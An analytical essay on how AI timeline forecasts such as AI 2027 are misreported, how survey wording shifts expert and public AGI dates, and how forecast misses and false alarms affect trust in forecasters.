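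Other outlets made subtler changes. In the trade press, Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* calls 2027 a "central estimate", a term that fits a median, but 2027 was the mode. The subtitle of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) refers to the "Timeline for Humanity's End", although the revised dates were for AI capabilities. The Marketing AI Institute reported a "new consensus" that AGI "will arrive around 2030". This repeats the deterministic construal error by presenting a median as a fixed date, though the writer later mentions Kokotajlo's uncertainty.

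Some coverage kept the hedge. In May 2025, Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo on Interesting Times, a New York Times podcast, with a forecast that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. But "by 2027" could mean before the start or the end of that year, and in the scenario superintelligence arrives near the end.

These are only a few articles, and the group singled out several of them because it was unhappy with them, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary readers make the same mistakes. But they do show that a modal year can become a central estimate or a firm prediction before ordinary readers see it.

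### Was 2027 a good title?

The authors wanted to be concrete because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing and real to people than an abstract argument and gives others something definite to disagree with. The scenario's readers included US vice president JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

When a concrete prediction is wrong, people can also measure how wrong it was, which they couldn't do with a forecast that AI will be very powerful "in the coming years". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with events and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

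Critics reply that a year in a title encourages people to think "they predicted 2027", whatever the authors write underneath. They argue that if 2027 passes without superintelligence, many people will conclude that these forecasters are always wrong and pay less attention to the next warning. The critics would have preferred a year between 2028 and 2030, because it would have been closer to the authors' medians and kept the scenario relevant for longer. The forecasters may already have lost some credibility when their medians moved later. According to the Marketing AI Institute, sceptics including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus claimed victory at that point.

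They made this claim too soon. It is October 2026, so events cannot yet have shown that 2027, the year in the title, was wrong. The forecast dates have also moved earlier as well as later. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier, and in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier again.

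The arguments for concreteness are good reasons to name a specific year, but they don't favour 2027 over 2029. A story set in 2029 would have been just as vivid, and its predictions just as easy to check. A better defence of the early year is that people need warning of a danger that could arrive soon, even if the chance is less than 50%, just as a town prepares for a flood it doesn't expect this year. But that defence fits a scenario presented as an early case, and AI 2027 presented its scenario as a best guess. The note added in November 2025 could easily have been included that April, and one sentence under the title giving a mode and a median would have answered most of the later complaints.

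*AI 2040*, the group's next scenario, was published in July 2026 and is a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that it is a proposal and not a prediction. Anyone who read the title *AI 2027* as a forecast could easily think the new title postpones that forecast by thirteen years.

### Asking for a year or asking for a chance

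The date a forecaster gives can depend on how the question is asked. Researchers can name a year and ask for the chance ("How likely is it by 2050?"), or name a chance and ask for the year ("By what year is it 50% likely?"). The choice makes no difference to someone with a settled forecast, because both answers are points on the same curve. The invented forecaster, who puts the chance at 52% by the end of 2030, would give that same date if asked when the chance reaches 52%.

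AI researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is asked. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one form of question throughout. Half named the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave its chance of arriving within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

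Counting from 2023, those answers correspond to 2040 and 2057. The published median of 2047 combines both groups and matches neither group's answer. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined median moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The wording did not cause that change, since both surveys used both forms. Grace and colleagues also point out that even the later 2023 answer, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

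The answers may differ so much because people who have to name a year for 90% must assume that the machine will arrive eventually, while people who give the chance for each period can keep every chance low. The periods listed may also suggest what a reasonable answer looks like. A survey that mentions 50 years, for example, may make that seem an ordinary time to wait. Either way, many respondents seem to work out a forecast only when asked, and to use the question itself in their reasoning.

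Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put both forms of question to the public. They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view, not what AI would be able to do. In May 2024, they surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. Each person answered one form of the question. The table gives the median answers.

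| Question | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists now (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that one will exist by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance that one will exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Year by which it is 10% likely | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which it is 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which it is 90% likely | 2075 | 2100 |
| Chance that no such system will ever exist | 25% | 10% |

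The public's answers look contradictory. Those who gave chances gave only a 60% chance by 2100, but those who named years were 90% sure by 2075. The last row may explain why. Someone who gives a 25% chance to "never" can't be more than 75% sure it will happen by any year, so they have no year to name when asked when they would be 90% sure. The form that asked for years had no option for "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made its dates too early.

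However, when they fitted a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the median forecasts from the two forms. The large effect among the researchers in 2023 did not clearly reappear, either because the subject was different or because people's answers varied so widely that a real difference would be hard to detect. Among the public, the average year for a 50% chance was 2179, more than a century after the median answer of 2050, because some people gave very distant years. The wording may still affect the public's answers, which is a reason to check whether "never" was an option before using a date from any survey.

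### A date with a condition attached

Some forecast dates depend on a condition that is easily lost in retelling. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results from June 2026, the median expert's median year for AGI was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts had given that assumption an 80% chance of being true. Someone who hears only the year could easily take it to mean a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the forecast implies a lower chance.

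Imagine 100 possible futures. AGI arrives before 2100 in 80 of them. In half of those, 40 futures, it arrives by 2050, and in the other 40 it arrives between 2050 and 2100. In the remaining 20 it arrives later or never. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The median without the condition is the year by which AGI has arrived in 50 of the 100 futures. That year is later than 2050, but the two published figures don't show how much later.

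The 40% is approximate because both figures are medians across many experts, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For example, three experts might give AGI a 50%, 80% and 90% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they might give it a 20%, 50% and 90% chance, in the same order, of arriving by 2050. Multiplying each expert's two numbers gives 10%, 40% and 81%, and the median is 40%, the same as multiplying the medians. If the first two experts swapped their answers about 2050, the medians would still be 80% and 50%, but the products would be 25%, 16% and 81%, with a median of 25%. Multiplying the medians works best if the experts who are surest that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest, which seems likely.

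The researchers' forecast of 2047 is also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", of the kind a very large war might cause. A respondent who gave a 50% chance by 2047 on that assumption, but saw a 10% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent the milestone by then, would put the overall chance at 0.90 × 50%, or 45%.

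## Do AI forecasts change what the public expects?

Nobody can tell whether a forecast changed people's expectations without knowing what they expected before they read it. There are many polls about AI, but most measure worry or approval. Fewer cover what people think will happen, and even fewer cover when they expect it to happen.

### What people expect before they see a forecast

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked Swedes whether they expected AI to bring about three changes and, if so, when. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in 2024, and 1,026 took part. One change was "computers/robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans", which the researchers treat as a description of AGI. The other two were superintelligent machines beyond human control and a very large increase in unemployment. For each change, people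 could answer only that it would or would not happen, and those who said it would then chose one of six periods.

| When people expect it | AI that does all jobs as well as humans | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Very large increase in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In less than 1 year | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| In 1–5 years | 4.1% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| In 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% | 18.8% |
| In 11–15 years | 6.7% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
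| In 16–20 years | 3.1% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| It will not happen | 71.6% | 66.1% | 59.1% |

Only 28.4% of respondents expected AI that can do every job. This figure doesn't measure how likely they thought such AI was. Someone who gave it a 40% chance would presumably have answered that it won't happen, which the researchers count as "never".

The abstract places the public's expectation of AGI "beyond 20 years", which doesn't fit the table very well. Among people who expected AGI, the most common answer was 6–10 years and the median was 11–15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. So the Swedish public was mostly split between people who thought AGI would not happen and those who expected it fairly soon.

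More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI that can do every job. These answers could be consistent, since a machine might be more intelligent than any person and still do some jobs badly, such as nursing. Or people may have answered each question separately, without a single picture of the future in mind. Fors Connolly and colleagues warn that the wording of their question about jobs may have made people more sceptical. It resembles the question about occupations in Grace and colleagues' survey, for which researchers gave a much later date than for the question about tasks.

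The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also surveys members of the American public and asks them for probabilities. They generally expect less from AI than the experts do. Murphy and colleagues report that the median member of the public expected generative AI to assist with 10% of US work hours by 2030, compared with the median expert's 18%. To check whether careless answers explained the gap, the researchers compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group systematically expected faster progress.

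One question from the panel's first survey shows how public expectations changed over time. Panellists gave the chances that AI's impact would reach different levels by 2040 on the "Technological Richter Scale", the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Someone who gives each of those levels a 50% chance has an expected level of 7.5.

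The Forecasting Research Institute first asked this question in the summer of 2025 and repeated it in April and May 2026. The public's average barely changed over nine months of news about AI, moving from 7.18 to 7.25. Individuals may still have changed their minds, because increases and decreases would cancel out in the average. Over the same period, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the superforecasters and the public doubled.

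### The chance of losing one's own job

Many more people have thought about their own job than about AGI. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers for "the probability (0-100%) that you will lose your job due to generative AI" in the next two years. The average answer was 20% in March 2026, when they first asked everyone in their survey this question. Workers who used generative AI at work averaged 25%, and those who didn't averaged 18%.

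An average of 18% does not describe a typical worker. Of those who didn't use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%, so for the group to average 18%, the other 47% must have averaged between 33% and 38%. Some of them may have answered 50% because they had no idea, as people often do.

These numbers are also hard to reconcile with what workers believe about losing their job for any reason. Hartley and colleagues cite a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which workers in 2024 gave an average chance of 13% for the following year. If the chance stayed the same in the second year, the two-year risk would be 1 − 0.87², or about 24%, and AI alone would account for most of it. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) cites another survey, in which the average American gave a 22% chance of losing their job in the next five years. That would leave almost no risk from other causes,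 such as bankruptcies, recessions and conflicts with managers. The surveys questioned different people at different times, but many respondents probably estimate whichever risk they are asked about without checking the answer against their other beliefs.

The Economist also reports that nearly one in five American workers told a pollster that AI or automation was "very" or "somewhat" likely to replace them. This figure is a share of workers, so it is close to the 20% average only by coincidence.

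### Polls from the autumn of 2026

Most Americans were uneasy about AI by the autumn of 2026. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When asked about American AI companies, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

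None of these answers contains a date. People can think that development is too fast whether they expect human-level AI next year or in 2060. The words "could potentially" also let people say they are very concerned about something they consider improbable. A person who gives human extinction a 2% chance has good reason to be concerned. Rising worry therefore doesn't show that the public has adopted the shorter timelines of some forecasters.

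### An experiment with three dates

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University came closest to testing how reading an AI timeline affects people. In March 2024, they surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read a short text about "transformative AI" that threatens jobs and would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group read nothing about a timeline.

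According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each vignette described experts who predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs. They also rated their confidence in these estimates, their worry about job loss, and their support for several policies.

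Menon and Zhang based the experiment on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think about the near future concretely and the distant future in vague, general terms. A threat two years away should therefore feel more real than one 36 years away, and people who feel threatened might ask the government to act.

The results did not follow that pattern:

- **Expected dates.** People who read about the rapid development of AI expected automation somewhat sooner, but the change was too small to matter much.
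- **Worry.** When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that read a vignette, these people were modestly more worried about unemployment caused by technology than the control group. Taken separately, only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss.
- **Policy.** The vignettes did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, whether the researchers combined the groups or not.

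The university's article opens by claiming that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. This doesn't fit the article's later statement about the 2060 version, or the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), where Menon and Zhang write that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern.

The experiment doesn't show that a distant date frightens people more than a near one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, two groups of that size have to differ by almost six percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

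The pattern that Menon and Zhang found could arise even if all three vignettes had nearly the same effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50% of the control group is worried, compared with 54% of those who read the 2026 or 2030 vignette and 56% of those who read the 2060 one. Only the 2060 group is significantly more worried than the control group. The three groups combined average 54.7%, and that difference from the control group is also just significant because the combined group is larger. But the 2060 and 2026 groups differ by only two points, which could easily be chance. The comparison between dates is the more important result, and the university's article says that people who read about an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about a distant one.

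### Why did the date matter so little?

Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. In March 2024, the end of 2026 was less than three years away, and readers might have doubted that machines would replace nurses by then. Those who rejected the date may also have rejected the rest of the text.

This can explain why the 2026 version had little effect, but it doesn't fully explain why the 2060 version would worry anyone. Someone who was 45 in 2024 will be 81 in 2060, so if she believed the date and was thinking about her own job, she should have felt relieved. Perhaps readers of that version accepted that experts expect machines to do the work of teachers and nurses, and paid little attention to the year. The year would then matter mainly because an implausible one discredits the forecast. Menon and Zhang could have tested this by asking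 people how believable they found the forecast, but they note that they did not examine the credibility of expert forecasts.

They put more emphasis on another explanation, that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". The small change in expected dates fits this, as does the panel's public average, which barely moved in nine months. But it is hard to tell stubbornness from sensible doubt. The vignette gave no evidence for its date, and most participants had probably already heard confident predictions about AI that contradicted one another, so a reasonable person would give one more little weight. Those who doubted the 2026 date also look right so far. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to it.

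A third possibility is that the vignette was too weak. Participants read one short text once, whereas someone who follows the news may read about AI and jobs every week. The text did have some effect, because the combined groups became more worried. But their policy preferences stayed the same, and no explanation based on dates accounts for that. Menon and Zhang point to other research in which making a risk feel closer did not necessarily increase support for policies against it. People can worry about losing their job and still doubt that a basic income would help, or that the government would ever pay it.

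The date probably made little difference because readers were given only a year and an unnamed group of experts, which was hardly any reason to change their minds. Better evidence for the date might have changed their beliefs more, which would count against the idea that those beliefs are fixed.

The vignettes also varied the date when AI would arrive, not the probability. Readers could easily reject a flat claim like "Transformative AI will arrive in 2026". Many more might have believed a weaker claim, such as "a 10% chance by 2026", and a 10% chance of losing one's profession within three years is still alarming. We can't tell from Menon and Zhang's results how people would have reacted to that forecast, or to a range such as "between 2026 and 2060".

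### Other experiments on AI and jobs

Two newer experiments also gave people information about AI and jobs. The information did not include the probability of an event or a range of dates, but in both experiments it changed some of the beliefs the researchers measured.

*Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. Respondents estimated what percentage of current jobs generative AI would replace in one, five and ten years. One group then read that a "well-known study" estimated that "14% of current jobs could be replaced by GenAI in the future". Another group read the same sentence with 47% in place of 14%. Both groups then answered the question again.

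In both countries, people revised their estimates after reading the sentence, which suggests that beliefs about AI and jobs can change. However, participants had to give a percentage just after seeing one. Some may have copied the number because it was in front of them, or because they assumed the researchers wanted them to, without changing what they believed about the future.

Answers to other questions suggest the change was partly real. American workers who came to expect more replacement also expected weaker demand for labour in the short term, but they were no more willing to learn or use generative AI. Japanese workers who raised their estimates became more willing to use it at work.

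The 14% and the 47% are shares of jobs, though the workers who took part could easily have taken either figure for the chance of losing their own job. The original studies estimated how many jobs are *exposed* to automation, not how many will be replaced. Aoki and colleagues changed the word because they thought participants would find "exposed" ambiguous. They did not name the studies' authors, so that people's opinions of the source would not affect their answers. They also left out a date, because the studies gave none, whereas Menon and Zhang gave their participants a date but no number.

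Battiston, Boffa and colleagues used a longer text and a much larger sample in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Even in the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The other participants read three paragraphs from a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and in the pessimistic version, fewer jobs and worse working conditions. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and described both possibilities.

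The pessimistic text raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic text lowered it by 2.6 points. This effect on political opinion is clearer than the one Menon and Zhang found, but the politician also promised policies to match each prediction, so readers may have responded to the promise rather than the forecast. The larger sample also made small effects easier to detect.

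Of all the texts in these experiments, the balanced one came closest to an honest statement of uncertainty, though it contained no numbers. It said things might go well or badly, and it raised the demand for intervention by 4.0 points, a similar but weaker reaction than the one to the text saying things would go badly. People may therefore still want action when a forecaster admits uncertainty. But the balanced text also mentioned possible job losses, so we can't tell whether readers responded to the uncertainty or just to the bad news.

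The direction of the forecast mattered less for views on specific policies. All three texts, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, although some of these effects were barely statistically significant. Similarly, Menon and Zhang's combined result shows that people became more worried whichever dates they read. In both experiments, simply raising the subject may have caused part of the effect.

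Battiston and colleagues also measured what people did. Participants could choose a petition about AI and then follow a link to sign it on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. Experiments that measure only stated opinions, such as Menon and Zhang's, may therefore exaggerate how much a forecast would affect behaviour.

People may learn more about AI from using it than from reading forecasts. Hartley and colleagues found that workers who used AI for ten more hours a week rated their chance of losing their job to it 3.2 percentage points higher, even compared with others in the same broad occupation and demographic group. Workers with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming and mathematics, while less fearful workers more often used it for writing. The researchers think workers become afraid when they see AI do a central part of their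 job. That is plausible, but the hours of use were not randomly assigned, and workers who already fear for their jobs may spend more time learning to use AI.

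## What happens to trust when a forecast seems to fail?

Two forecasters publish the chance that AI will reach a certain milestone by the end of next year. Forecaster A gives it 40% and forecaster B gives it 10%. The deadline passes and AI hasn't reached the milestone. This one result is only weak evidence about how good either forecaster is, though many people would take it to show that B was right and A was wrong.

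### How far should trust fall?

A gave a 60% chance that AI would not reach the milestone in time, and B gave a 90% chance. A reader who thought each forecast had a 50% chance of being the right one should, now that AI has missed the milestone, give A's forecast 40% and B's 60%, because the odds between them are 60 to 90, or 2 to 3.

The Brier scores make the difference look bigger. A scores (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 and B scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, so A's penalty is sixteen times as large. But if AI had reached the milestone, A would have scored 0.36 and B 0.81, and the odds would have moved to 4 to 1 in A's favour. Even if 40% was the right probability, B had a 60% chance of scoring better on this question. We need results from more than one question to begin to tell the two apart. If A and B disagree in the same way about ten unrelated events and none of them happens, the odds in B's favour grow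 to about 58 to 1.

A forecast has an apparent miss when the outcome it gave the lower probability happens. Both forecasters thought AI would probably not reach the milestone, and it didn't, so A's forecast didn't even have an apparent miss.

When a forecast really does seem to miss, that is stronger evidence against the forecaster, but often not by much. Suppose a volcanologist gives an eruption a 20% chance and the volcano erupts. A local resident had been 90% sure that the volcanologist was well calibrated, and had given a 10% chance to the possibility that events this expert rates at 20% happen 40% of the time. The eruption was twice as likely under the second possibility, so the odds of good calibration fall from 9:1 to 9:2, and the resident should now be about 82% sure. If the volcanologist had said 1%, and the resident's alternative was still 40%, the resident's confidence should drop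 to about 18%. An apparent miss should therefore reduce trust more when the forecast gave a lower probability to what happened.

### When the unlikely thing happens

Jenkins, Harris and Lark found in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* that two experts who mean the same probability can lose different amounts of trust if they word it differently. The resident's calculation depends on the probability, not the wording, so by that calculation both experts should lose the same amount.

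In the first of their three experiments, 291 people read about an eruption of the fictional Mount Ablon. A volcanologist had described the prospect of lava flowing 3.5 km from the volcano as "unlikely", a "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)", depending on the group. Participants rated how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how far they trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information, and the researchers averaged the two ratings to measure credibility. Participants then learned that the lava had flowed further than 3.5 km and rated the expert again.

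Before the outcome, the wording made no reliable difference to the expert's credibility. Afterwards, the expert lost credibility in all four groups, most after saying "unlikely" and least after saying "20% likelihood". Even with the number added in brackets, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", the word did significantly worse than the number alone. Participants also rated "unlikely" as the least correct forecast and the number as the most correct. The researchers got the same results for credibility and correctness from another 300 people.

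The wording changed what people thought of the expert but not what they said they would do. After the lava flow, participants imagined that the volcanologist made the same forecast again two years later. They were about equally willing to evacuate the city whichever wording they had read, and many explained that it was better to be safe than sorry. In the two later experiments, which used a flood and a forest fire, participants said how much they would pay for home insurance. They would pay more after the disaster than before it, and the loss of credibility in the "unlikely" group again made no clear difference. Seeing a flood gives people a good reason to buy insurance, even if they now find the expert less credible.

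Giving a range of probabilities did not protect the expert's credibility any better than giving a single number. In the second experiment, experts who said "10–30% likelihood" and "20% likelihood" lost similar amounts of credibility, and both lost less than those who said "unlikely". In the third, Jenkins and colleagues added a narrower range of 15–25% and found no significant differences between the three numerical forecasts. They had expected ranges to do better, partly because of earlier work by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) on forecasts of a terrorist attack. As Jenkins and colleagues describe that work, people found a forecaster more credible after an apparent miss, and blamed the forecaster less, if the forecast had been a range. The findings may differ because the studies used different kinds of event or ranges of different sizes. These were ranges of *probability*, so we can't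 tell from the results whether a range of *dates* would protect someone who forecasts AI.

Among participants in the third experiment who were less good with numbers, the expert lost about 1.1 points on the five-point scale after the fire but only 0.6 after the flood. This is odd because people in a pilot study had rated the fire as harder to predict, so the expert would seem to deserve more forgiveness for it. Jenkins and colleagues advise caution about this result because even their less numerate participants were fairly good with numbers.

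### Words that point one way

One explanation for the harm done by "unlikely" is that people prefer numbers. If so, they should also rate numerical forecasts more favorably when the forecast turns out well. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) tested this with an imaginary financial adviser. The adviser told 258 people that a company's stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially over the next year, or had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. Participants imagined they had followed the forecast, investing if the chance was high and staying out if it was low. They then learned how the stock had performed, and rated the forecast's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

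| Forecast of a substantial rise | What the stock did | More credible adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Low chance | Rose | The one who said "20%" |
| Low chance | Fell | The one who said "unlikely" |
| High chance | Rose | No clear difference |
| High chance | Fell | No clear difference |

The top row reproduces the volcano result, but the second row shows the opposite, so a general preference for numbers can't explain both. Collins and Mandel found the same pattern in a second experiment with 601 people, where the numbers were 25% and 75%. The lack of a difference for high probabilities also fits an earlier paper by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, which found that numbers helped after an apparent miss only if the forecast had given a low probability.

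Collins and Mandel explain the pattern by directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or not happening. "Some chance" and "unlikely" can both describe a 20% probability, but "some chance" makes people think of the event happening and "unlikely" makes them think of it not happening. A low number is more ambiguous, because people can read "a 20% chance that the stock will rise" as drawing attention to the rise or as meaning that the stock probably won't rise. At high probabilities the ambiguity disappears, because "likely" and "70%" both direct attention to a rise.

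Listeners also take the direction as advice. An adviser who says that a stock is "unlikely" to rise seems to be saying "don't buy it", whereas "a 20% chance" could tempt someone looking for a long shot. A client who heard "unlikely" feels badly advised if the stock then rises, and gives the adviser more credit if it falls. In Collins and Mandel's second experiment, people who had not yet learned the outcome found words clearer as recommendations and numbers clearer as probabilities, although the adviser had not recommended anything in either case.

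A simpler explanation is that people hear "unlikely" as a chance well below 20%, which would make the forecast seem more wrong when the event happens and more right when it doesn't. Collins and Mandel reject this because participants who translated "unlikely" into a percentage gave an average of 48%. But that average is so strange, and the answers varied so widely, that some people may have misread the question. A person who answered 80% may have meant an 80% chance that the stock would *not* rise. Jenkins and colleagues describe a different task in which people did treat "unlikely" as almost impossible. People saw a chart of past floods and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart. So it is hard to know what probability the investors had in mind.

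A poster by Jenkins and Harris (2018), also called *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, provides better support for directionality. People judged forecasts less correct when the phrase pointed away from what later happened than when it pointed towards it, at both low and high probabilities. The effect was larger at high probabilities, where Collins and Mandel had found no difference between "likely" and a number. The direction of a phrase therefore seems to matter more than whether the forecast uses words or a number.

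Collins and Mandel also claim that the forecast's objective accuracy had almost no effect on credibility once they accounted for the implied advice, but their experiment supports this only weakly. When the adviser used a number, it was either 25% or 75%, so the forecast was off by 25 points if the likelier outcome happened and by 75 if it didn't. The accuracy measure for those forecasts therefore recorded only whether the likelier outcome had happened. When the adviser used a word, the researchers calculated accuracy from the percentage each participant said it meant, so any misreadings of that question also affected the measure. To find out whether people give more credit for a correct 90% than for a correct 60%, the researchers would have needed to use both numbers.

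Jenkins and colleagues recommend using numbers for unlikely events wherever possible. Numbers protect a forecaster's credibility when the unlikely event happens, but words can earn more credibility overall. If a forecaster calls five events "unlikely" and each really has a 20% chance, about four of them won't happen. According to Collins and Mandel's results, the forecaster will gain more credibility from those four than a colleague who said "20%", and lose more from the one that does happen. The gain and the loss were of similar size in their first experiment, so the forecaster who said "unlikely" would come out ahead. The better argument for numbers is that listeners find the probability clearer and are less likely to mistake the forecast for advice.

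### A winter of forecasts

In these experiments people judged a stranger by a single result, but they see a weather forecaster's successes and failures every week. Susan Joslyn, the psychologist who studied misreadings of rain forecasts, and Jared LeClerc used a computer game to imitate this repeated experience. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports the results, and LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes in detail the game and what players did.

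Each player manages a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Every evening the player sees a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decides whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If the player doesn't salt and the temperature falls to freezing, the company pays a $6,000 penalty. The best rule is to salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 17%, because a one-in-six chance of a $6,000 penalty costs $1,000 on average, the same as the salt. Players who manage their budgets well win a few real dollars.

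In the first experiment, 304 students played for 120 nights. One group saw only a temperature, such as 35°F. Another also saw the percentage chance of freezing, and a third saw the same chance as a number of days in 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and a recommendation, based on the best rule, about whether to salt. For half of the nights, LeClerc raised the average error of the temperature forecasts from about 3°F to about 6.5°F.

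Players who saw probabilities made better decisions. Among those who started with the more accurate forecasts, players who saw a percentage fell short of the best possible decision by an average of $223, compared with $330 for players who saw only a temperature. When the forecast errors doubled, the shortfall grew by $264 a night for the percentage group and $382 for the temperature group.

The results for trust are less encouraging. Players rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the forecasts to help them decide. Those who saw a percentage gave an average of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for those who saw only a temperature. But trust fell in every group when the errors doubled, and LeClerc did not find that it fell significantly less among players who saw probabilities. Probabilities made people trust the forecasts more to begin with and reduced the harm from using bad ones. That is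 a more accurate summary than LeClerc's description of probabilities as "a sort of insulation against distrust".

The players had good reason to trust the less accurate forecasts less. They were rating how useful the forecasts were, and the less accurate ones were less informative, even though their stated chances of freezing were still well calibrated. In the volcano experiment, by contrast, a single eruption gave people little information about the expert.

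Bad forecasts did more harm when they came first. Players who began with the larger errors gave an average trust rating of 2.0, which rose only to 2.4 when the forecasts improved. Players who began with the accurate forecasts had rated them 2.9. The first group did regain some trust, although LeClerc concludes that lost trust "could not be regained". They had only 60 nights to do so, and many had also lost money through bad luck early in the game. For players who began with the larger errors, probabilities no longer had a clear advantage for either trust or decisions.

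### Too many warnings

In the salting game, players who saw recommendations did no better than players who saw only a temperature, and didn't trust the forecasts any more. The recommendations should have been the easiest forecasts to use, since anyone who followed them would have made the best possible decisions, but on average players followed them for three nights and then stopped.

The recommendations produced many false alarms, which are warnings of events that don't happen. On the 60 nights with accurate forecasts, the computer advised salting 42 times, and on 25 of those 42 nights it didn't freeze. Players saw themselves repeatedly spending $1,000 for nothing. In another experiment, LeClerc explained the calculation behind the advice to some players and its long-term benefits to others. Neither explanation made players trust the forecasts significantly more or improved the average value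 of their decisions.

LeClerc and Joslyn then varied the number of false alarms in a new version of the game. The 388 players faced a $5,000 penalty, so the best rule was to salt at a 20% chance of freezing. Some players got advice based on this threshold, and others got advice based on a threshold of 10%, 30% or 40%. The compliance score in the table compares their decisions with those of players who got no advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no effect, and a higher score means players followed it more.

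| Chance at which the computer advised salting | Nights with that advice, out of 60 | False alarms | Freezing nights without a warning | Trust (1–6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 20% (best rule) | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.6 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.7 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.8 | 1.00 |

A warning system can become less useful even as people trust it more. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance did not keep rising with it. With the 40% threshold, the computer gave no warning on 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Players gave it their highest trust ratings but largely ignored its advice.

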